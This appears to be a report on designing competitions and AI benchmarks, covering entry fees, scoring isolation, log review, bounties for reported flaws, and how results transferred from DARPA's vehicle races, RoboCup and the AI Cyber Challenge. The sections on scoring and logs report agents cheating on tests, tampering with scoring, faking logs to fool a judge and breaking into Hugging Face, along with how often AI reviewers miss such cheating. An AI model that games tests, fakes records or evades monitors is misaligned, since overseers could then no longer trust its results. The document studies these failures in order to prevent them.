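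arXiv had tried other measures first. It began relying more on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers, as The Decoder reported. In May 2026 it announced penalties for authors who plainly had not checked AI-written text, for example because it contained invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce such rules at that scale. Such a rule also catches only careless authors. A thin paper with real references gets through.

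A prize for written ideas has the same problem, and the money gives people another reason to enter. If AI had brought ten times as many proposals to ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge, and two judges had each spent two hours on every proposal, judging would have taken 7,880 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Current models don't judge research proposals well enough to replace human judges.

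An entry fee discourages bulk entries without requiring anyone to read them. Suppose an AI-written essay costs $2 to produce and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000. It earns $5 on average, so submitting hundreds is profitable. With a $10 fee, each one loses $7 on average. A serious entrant with a one-in-ten chance still expects $500, so the fee hardly matters. But $10 means much more to some students than to others, and any fee puts off the newcomers many prizes hope to attract. The organiser could refund the fee for every entry that passes a first reading. Limiting the number of entries per person costs entrants nothing, but the organiser then has to check identities to stop people entering under several names.

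### Keeping the scoring out of reach

The most direct protection against cheating agents is to keep the scoring out of their reach. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but honest performance also fell because models could no longer check their work. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored honest performance and prevented tampering, but it didn't prevent other tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

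*CyberBinGym* (2026), a hacking benchmark from November, combines several protections. It runs the program under attack separately from the agent, puts a newly generated flag in each copy of the program, and gives credit for a correct flag only after checking how the agent obtained it. New flags matter because the agents in July had found one method that produced the flag for every task.

Isolation can be expensive. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays" from its new security work and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. A small organiser could run entries offline, as ARC Prize did, but that would exclude most commercial models and any agent that needs the internet. Blocking individual websites costs less, but the results are harder to interpret. When the company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, models' scores fell by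 about 15%, according to NIST. Some of that drop may have come from losing access to legitimate information.

Organisers should also confirm that every task has a solution. This would have removed much of the pressure that led to the July attack.

### Reading the logs

Reviewing only the winning runs takes less work than reviewing every run, but *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used an AI judge to review all 1,300 of its runs. The judge gave each run a suspicion score, from 0 for honest work to 0.85 or more for a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. An organiser could have a person review the runs with mid-range scores.

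AI reviewers miss much of the cheating on complicated tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested reviewers that caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. At the latter rates, 35 to 58 of every 100 winners who cheated would keep their prizes. Thorough review is also expensive. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, or roughly $300 per log, although this also paid for analysing the messages.

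The logs themselves may be unreliable. At least 96 of the July logs contained actions that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the judge they expected. Organisers should therefore record agents' actions from outside the computers the agents control. Announcing a review is fair to entrants, but organisers can keep its details private.

A review after the contest can't protect anyone an agent attacks during it. OpenAI says its existing monitoring, which wasn't running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone also has to act on the alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June and advised that the run did not need to stop. The organiser should name a person who can stop a run and tell them to do so whenever an agent leaves its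 permitted area.

### Penalties and rewards for reporting flaws

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three questions: whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. An organiser could cancel any score that a shortcut made misleading, whatever the agent's reasons for using it, and could also disqualify the team if the agent tampered with the scoring or the logs. An agent that opened a stray answer file but solved the task another way might deserve a rerun.

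Merely threatening disqualification may reduce cheating. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task. Clearer rules made no difference, but when o3 was warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in only three runs out of ten. The sample is tiny, and the July incident suggests a drawback. Agents that thought they had already ruined their chances volunteered for risky experiments because, as others pointed out, they had no score left to lose. An agent that has broken a rule should still be able to gain something by stopping and reporting it.

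Rewarding agents for reporting broken tasks gives them an honest way to finish. They might then call every hard task broken, so the organiser should include some tasks it knows are broken, give credit only for correct reports, and budget for checking reports on the other tasks.

Organisers should pay people who report flaws in the scoring. The audit method in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) requires a working demonstration that raises the score through an agent's normal actions, without altering the benchmark beforehand. The same requirement would make claims for a reward easy to check. But the reward has to compete with what someone could gain by keeping quiet. If exploiting a flaw would win someone $50,000 and they have an even chance of getting away with it, the flaw is worth $25,000 to them. A $500 reward would then bring in reports only from people who would have reported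 the flaw anyway. Organisers can get reports more cheaply by offering the rewards in a trial round, before there is a prize to win.

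## Finding out whether the results transfer

After a competition, entrants may take new jobs, sell a device they built for it or use its methods elsewhere, and other people may change their minds about what is possible. These four kinds of transfer (people, tools, methods and expectations) leave different evidence. A staff list shows where people went, and a parts list shows which sensor a later machine uses. Methods are harder to trace because engineers keep changing them, and expectations are harder still because few people write down what they used to believe.

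DARPA's driverless-vehicle races have the longest record. The agency wanted vehicles for the military, but the results reached taxi passengers first.

### From the desert to robotaxis

Google started its driverless-car project in early 2009, a little over a year after the Urban Challenge. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), Google's founders challenged the first engineers to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team in 2005, ran the project. Google's 2010 announcement, quoted in *What Google's driving at*, named three more race veterans. Chris Urmson had been the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, Mike Montemerlo had led the software work on Stanford's 2005 car, and Anthony Levandowski had entered a self-driving motorcycle.

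Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university on a Google team of about 15. The count is only a rough measure of what the races contributed, because it includes a 1995 computer science graduate and leaves out Levandowski, who came from Berkeley.

Some methods moved to Google with the people who had used them. Urmson's *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* lists several that Google kept, including machine learning, detailed maps and a mixture of lasers, cameras and radar. The maps also help settle an old argument over whether Carnegie Mellon's editors were avoiding the test when they spent two hours improving a route with aerial photographs. Urmson, who was on that team, writes that combining such data with what the vehicle sensed was new at the time, and Google went on to make high-resolution maps of whole cities. If engineers later adopt a shortcut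 for real products, it was probably more than a way to exploit the rules.

The best-known tool came from Team DAD, which finished twelfth. The team was led by two brothers with a loudspeaker company called Velodyne. It had relied on stereo cameras in the 2004 race and didn't like the results, so for 2005 it built a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The lidar had 64 lasers on a spinning mount and could scan in every direction, whereas most rivals' lasers each scanned a single line. According to PBS, the mounting failed after 26 miles and cut the power to the navigation system.

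Two years later, five of the six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge carried the commercial version, according to a company statement in LIDAR Magazine's *Velodyne Donates LiDAR and Robotic Artifacts to Smithsonian* (2011). Geo Week News' *DARPA Urban Challenge* gives the price as $75,000 and sales as "in the tens of units". Thirty sales would have brought in $2.25 million, slightly more than the first prize. Buntz (2025) reports in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* that lidars for cars now cost a few hundred dollars, but he credits two decades of competition between manufacturers for that. The races gave Velodyne a reason to build the sensor and some early customers, which an organiser who followed only the winners would have missed.

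Google's project, now called Waymo, has become a large service. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, by its own count (Waymo, 2026). By March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). In October it was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), with a fleet of roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

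Waymo's cars still get help from people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed data from the state regulator for July to September. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, and remote staff helped them about 162,000 times, or once every 206 miles. In 2005, DARPA's vehicles had to drive 132 miles with no help, but on a closed desert route, so the comparison doesn't show that Stanley drove better. It does suggest that full autonomy was a stricter condition than a taxi company needs.

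The service is also far from profitable. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports Waymo's results together with those of some smaller businesses, and that division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In February, Waymo raised $16 billion in one funding round, 8,000 times the 2005 prize.

### The unmanned combat vehicles that never came

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA cited this goal to explain why it chose a vehicle race. Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle driven remotely by a person would have counted.

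Experts had doubts before the first race. A 2002 National Academies report found it unclear whether the technology could keep up with the Army's plans, and Urmson summarises the report as finding that the 2015 goal was out of reach. In 2012, RS JPO, the office in charge of military ground robots, still described itself in its *UGS Roadmap Addendum* as "poised to be the lead" in meeting the goal.

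By then the Army had cancelled its main project for autonomous navigation, a decision the US Government Accountability Office examined in *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012). The contractor had finished about 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software, but some of the hardest work remained, such as getting the system to drive at higher speeds and safely follow a soldier. In 2011 a panel of robotics experts compared the system with six others, including Google's car, and concluded that its basic navigation was nothing special. The panel spent only ten days on the comparison and ran no field tests. It also noted that the Army's system could drive off-road, while the commercial ones had stayed almost entirely on paved roads.

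A more basic problem was that the Defense Department had never formally established that it needed such a vehicle. Army officials had tried to get a requirement approved, but priorities kept changing. The Army expected to free about $2.5 billion over five years by cancelling the system and the vehicle meant to carry it.

The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, eventually admitted that it would fall well short of the goal, which had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army did send thousands of ground robots to Afghanistan, as Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2015* (2015) reports, and found them useful for jobs such as dealing with roadside bombs, but it had not replaced a third of its combat vehicles. A later programme for robotic combat vehicles was still at the prototype stage in 2025, according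 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. The Army cancelled that programme too, and in August 2025 it asked companies about a commercial alternative, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*.

Oshkosh, the truck maker whose TerraMax finished fifth in the 2005 race, kept working on autonomous driving. In January 2025, more than 19 years after the race, it won what Marine Corps Times' *Marine Corps missile truck first to be produced with off-road autonomy* (2025) calls the Pentagon's first production contract for off-road autonomous driving. The vehicle is an uncrewed missile launcher, and Oshkosh Defense's *U.S. Marine Corps Expands Autonomous Fires Capability* (2026) announced another $92 million in orders.

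Oshkosh may have kept little of TerraMax's software. The new vehicle's autonomy comes from another company, Forterra, and an earlier version used a government-owned system, according to the U.S. Army's *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*. However, an Oshkosh employee quoted in *Marines Train on Robotic Truck for Future Convoys* traced the company's later work to the races. Oshkosh probably kept more of its experience and its interest in the market than of its code.

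Google and the Army could both draw on the progress made in the races. Google had a use for driverless cars and kept paying its engineers for years, while the Army could not decide what it needed. Before announcing a safety competition, an organiser should therefore ask which developer would install a winning defence and who there would be responsible for it.

### Soccer robots and warehouses

Raffaello D'Andrea led Cornell University's robot soccer team, which won RoboCup's small-size league four times between 1999 and 2003. He then co-founded Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots carry shelves of products to warehouse workers. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in 2012 and by 2025 had more than a million robots in its warehouses.

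Robot soccer was good preparation for warehouse work, since both involve moving many small robots quickly without collisions, but the kickers and dribble bars that teams spent years refining had no use there. The clearest transfer from RoboCup was a person who knew how to coordinate robots. The idea for the business came from another founder, Mick Mountz, who knew why a warehouse would want them because he had seen how expensive it was to fill orders at Webvan, a failed online grocer.

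### Software from the underground search

Several teams in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge published their code. CERBERUS, the winner, released a program that plans how a robot should explore an unknown space, and the Carnegie Mellon team released exploration software along with a simulator for testing it. Other researchers have since built on these programs and compared new methods against them.

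This transfer is useful but fairly limited, because a researcher can compare a new planner with an old one without testing either in a mine. There is evidence of practical use from Emesent, a company on the CSIRO Data61 team that sells laser scanners for drones to carry through mines and map them. But Emesent's basic technology was older than the contest, since CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, spun the company out in 2018, when the challenge had barely started. The contest gave Emesent difficult caves in which to improve and advertise a product it already had.

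### How much humanoid robots owe to the Robotics Challenge

Humanoid robots attracted little commercial interest in 2015, when many of them fell over in DARPA's contest. Companies now make them in large numbers, and some of the people and firms behind them took part in the contest. DARPA paid Boston Dynamics to build the Atlas robots that several teams used, and the company introduced an electric Atlas in 2024. Jerry Pratt, who helped lead the runner-up team from IHMC, became chief technology officer of the humanoid company Figure. Samsung is now the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics, which came out of KAIST, though Rainbow was founded before the contest.

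Schaft, a Japanese company, scored the most points in the 2013 trial, but Google, which had just bought it, withdrew it from the final. Alphabet closed the company in 2018. People who recount the contest's successes tend to leave Schaft out.

The software changed more than the people did. In 2015 most robots relied on prepared plans and an operator's help. Many of today's robots learn to walk by trial and error in simulation, which is also how the Tsinghua soccer champions learned to chase and kick a ball. Much of that approach came from machine-learning research done after 2015, along with faster processors and cheaper motors. Unitree, one of the largest Chinese robot makers, started in 2016 with four-legged robots.

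The contest therefore seems to have contributed some experienced people, one influential robot and a clear record of what did not work. Later advances in machine learning probably explain more of why robots now stay upright. Nobody can reliably measure how much each contributed, partly because their effects overlap. For example, an engineer who learned in 2015 why robots fall may be better at designing a simulation to train them to stay upright.

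### What the Beijing races reveal

China has since turned humanoid competitions into large public events. In April 2025, 21 robots started a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, on a separate track, and six finished. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, needed three battery changes and had people running beside it. A year later the winning robot, built by the phone maker Honor, finished in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record.

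A road race is a good test of whether a robot's motors stay cool and its joints survive tens of thousands of steps, and any loss of balance is public. Cutting the winning time by about two-thirds in one year is real progress in hardware and control.

A half-marathon hardly tests a robot's hands or judgement. Firefighting requires both, and most teams failed to finish the firefighting mission at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games. A buyer might think that humanoids had overtaken people after seeing only the race, or that they were useless after seeing only the firefighting. Neither event shows how many spare robots a team brought, how often its robot failed in practice or whether customers can buy the same machine.

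The games may still change expectations, which can bring in investors and students, as DARPA's races did. DARPA told Congress that applicants to graduate engineering programmes were citing the Grand Challenge, and that its managers were getting proposals from people new to the agency. These effects can be valuable even when the games give a misleading impression of the technology, but an organiser shouldn't count excitement as evidence that the technology works.

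### What would have happened anyway

Research on driverless cars was decades old by 2004. Urmson describes Ernst Dickmanns's work on computer vision for vehicles in the 1980s and 1990s, and a Carnegie Mellon system that used a neural network to steer. By 1997, with radar added, that system let vehicles drive thousands of miles. Research on road driving then faded as funding shifted to the military, until DARPA's announcement "reenergized" the field.

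That is evidence that the races mattered, although Urmson made his name in them. His account also supports the explanation that better technology made the progress possible. Carnegie Mellon could plan its routes so precisely because high-resolution aerial images had recently become available. Computers were also getting faster. Without the races, someone might have returned to the problem a few years later with the same tools. If the races brought the robotaxi industry forward by three years, their benefit is what people gain from having robotaxis three years sooner, rather than the value of the whole industry.

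Selective memory exaggerates the importance of the races. DARPA's 43 semi-finalist teams in 2005 had more than 1,000 members, and most accounts of what came later follow perhaps a dozen of those people. Talented engineers who never entered a race also founded companies. To learn how the race affected careers, a researcher would need to compare entrants with similar people who didn't enter.

DARPA's selection process offers a starting point for such a comparison. After its first site visits, DARPA chose 40 semi-finalists and named nine teams as alternates, then admitted three of the nine after a second round of visits. At about 23 members per team, roughly 70 people narrowly got in and 140 narrowly missed. A researcher could compare the two groups' companies, patents and papers over the following 20 years. The groups are small and DARPA presumably admitted the better teams, so only a large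 difference would be informative. The study would also measure only the effect of reaching the qualifying event, since the rejected teams had built vehicles too.

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that after the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851, US patenting rose by about 40% more in technologies that won prizes there than in other technologies. This suggests that publicity can steer inventors towards a field, but the judges may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. They also awarded the prizes to finished inventions, so an inducement prize for a robot or a safety method could work differently.

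### Releasing code in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA planned for transfer from the start in its AI Cyber Challenge, the contest in finding and patching software flaws. In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, which are better evidence of usefulness because no organiser had designed them to be findable.

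DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and it set aside another $1.4 million to get the technology into important software. This is much better than waiting for a company to hire the winners. But published code can still be too specific to the contest to use elsewhere. Members of Team Atlanta, which won the $4 million first prize, later reported that outsiders could barely use any of the seven systems, because each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed.

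They built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers and moved their own system onto it, where it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. The method transferred, but only after extra engineering that the competition's scoring had not rewarded. An organiser can avoid some of this by having a stranger install each finalist's system from its written instructions before the last prize payment.

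### Whether safety findings last

AI models change much faster than trucks, so a safety finding can become outdated within months. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Researchers outside the Inverse Scaling Prize found that most of its winning trends did not last in larger models. The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found did carry over to larger models, but larger models are not necessarily newer, and the test was part of the same study.

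Attacks seem to transfer better, at least between models of the same period. Selected attacks that broke the strongest model in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest often worked on the others too, but that doesn't show how long they kept working.

Gray Swan's repeated contests on prompt injection could provide better evidence. The company could replay a sample of old attacks on each new model and give a few skilled people time to adapt them, in case the developer has blocked only the exact wording. It would also have to replay them on the original model, because an attack that worked once often fails when repeated on the same model. Suppose an attack works on 30% of repeats on the old model and 10% on the new one. Comparing the new rate with the attack's original success would suggest a fall from 100% to 10%, when the real fall was from 30% to 10%.

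### Planning the retest before the event

An organiser who waits until after the contest to plan a retest will be tempted to choose models on which the winner does well. It's better to publish the plan with the rules. For the imagined email contest, held in March 2027 with $100,000 for the best defence, the plan could look like this:

1. **Dates.** Retest in October 2027 and again in October 2028.
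2. **Models.** Name three developers and use the most capable assistant each one sells on the retest date. The organiser can't name versions that don't exist yet, but it can fix the rule for choosing them.
3. **Outside teams.** Sign up two groups that will not enter the contest. One installs the defence using only the published instructions, and the other writes new attacks after studying how the defence works.
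4. **Comparison.** Test every assistant with and without the defence, and test the runner-up's entry too. If the runner-up does equally well later, the contest's ranking meant little.
5. **Standard.** Count the defence as holding up if it stops at least half of the leaks and reduces success on ordinary email tasks by no more than two percentage points.
6. **Money.** Pay the winner $60,000 immediately and $20,000 after each retest that the defence passes on at least two of the three assistants.

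The new attacks should also be run on the assistant from the original contest, because the winning score may partly reflect luck. Suppose 40 teams enter defences that each let through 8% of attacks on average. In a test with 400 attacks, the luckiest defence would let through only about 5%. The winner would then look worse in a retest, even if its defence worked as well as before.

These invented results for October 2027 show how an organiser could interpret the first retest. Each test uses 400 attacks.

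| Assistant and attacks | Leaks without the defence | Leaks with it | Leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant, contest attacks | 160 (40%) | 20 (5%) | 87.5% |
| Original assistant, new attacks | 160 (40%) | 32 (8%) | 80% |
| Later assistant A, new attacks | 80 (20%) | 40 (10%) | 50% |
| Later assistant B, new attacks | 120 (30%) | 24 (6%) | 80% |
| Later assistant C, new attacks | 8 (2%) | 6 (1.5%) | 25% |

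The defence was slightly worse against new attacks on the original assistant, which could be luck or could mean that it suited the contest's attacks. It worked just as well on assistant B, but only just met the standard on assistant A. There, the leak rate fell by 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.5, so the true fall could plausibly be from 5 to 15 points, or between a quarter and three-quarters of the leaks. Using 1,600 attacks instead of 400 would halve the standard error.

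Assistant C leaked only eight times without the defence, so a difference of two leaks is almost no evidence of whether the defence helped. A sponsor might still be tempted to advertise C's leak rate, which is the lowest in the table. The rules should require a minimum number of leaks without the defence, perhaps 40, before a result counts. If the attackers can't reach that number, they should get more time. If they still fail, the organiser should report that the assistant was too hard to break for this test.

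The defence met the standard on assistants A and B, so under these rules the winner would receive its first $20,000, provided that ordinary email still worked. The organiser should publish the results for all three assistants, including C, and keep the defence available for the 2028 test even if the winning team has moved on.

Tracking people after the competition needs a separate plan. The organiser can ask every entrant at registration for permission to contact them after one, three and five years. It can also ask the same questions of people who applied but did not get in. It should pay a small amount for each reply, because people who have left the field have little other reason to answer.
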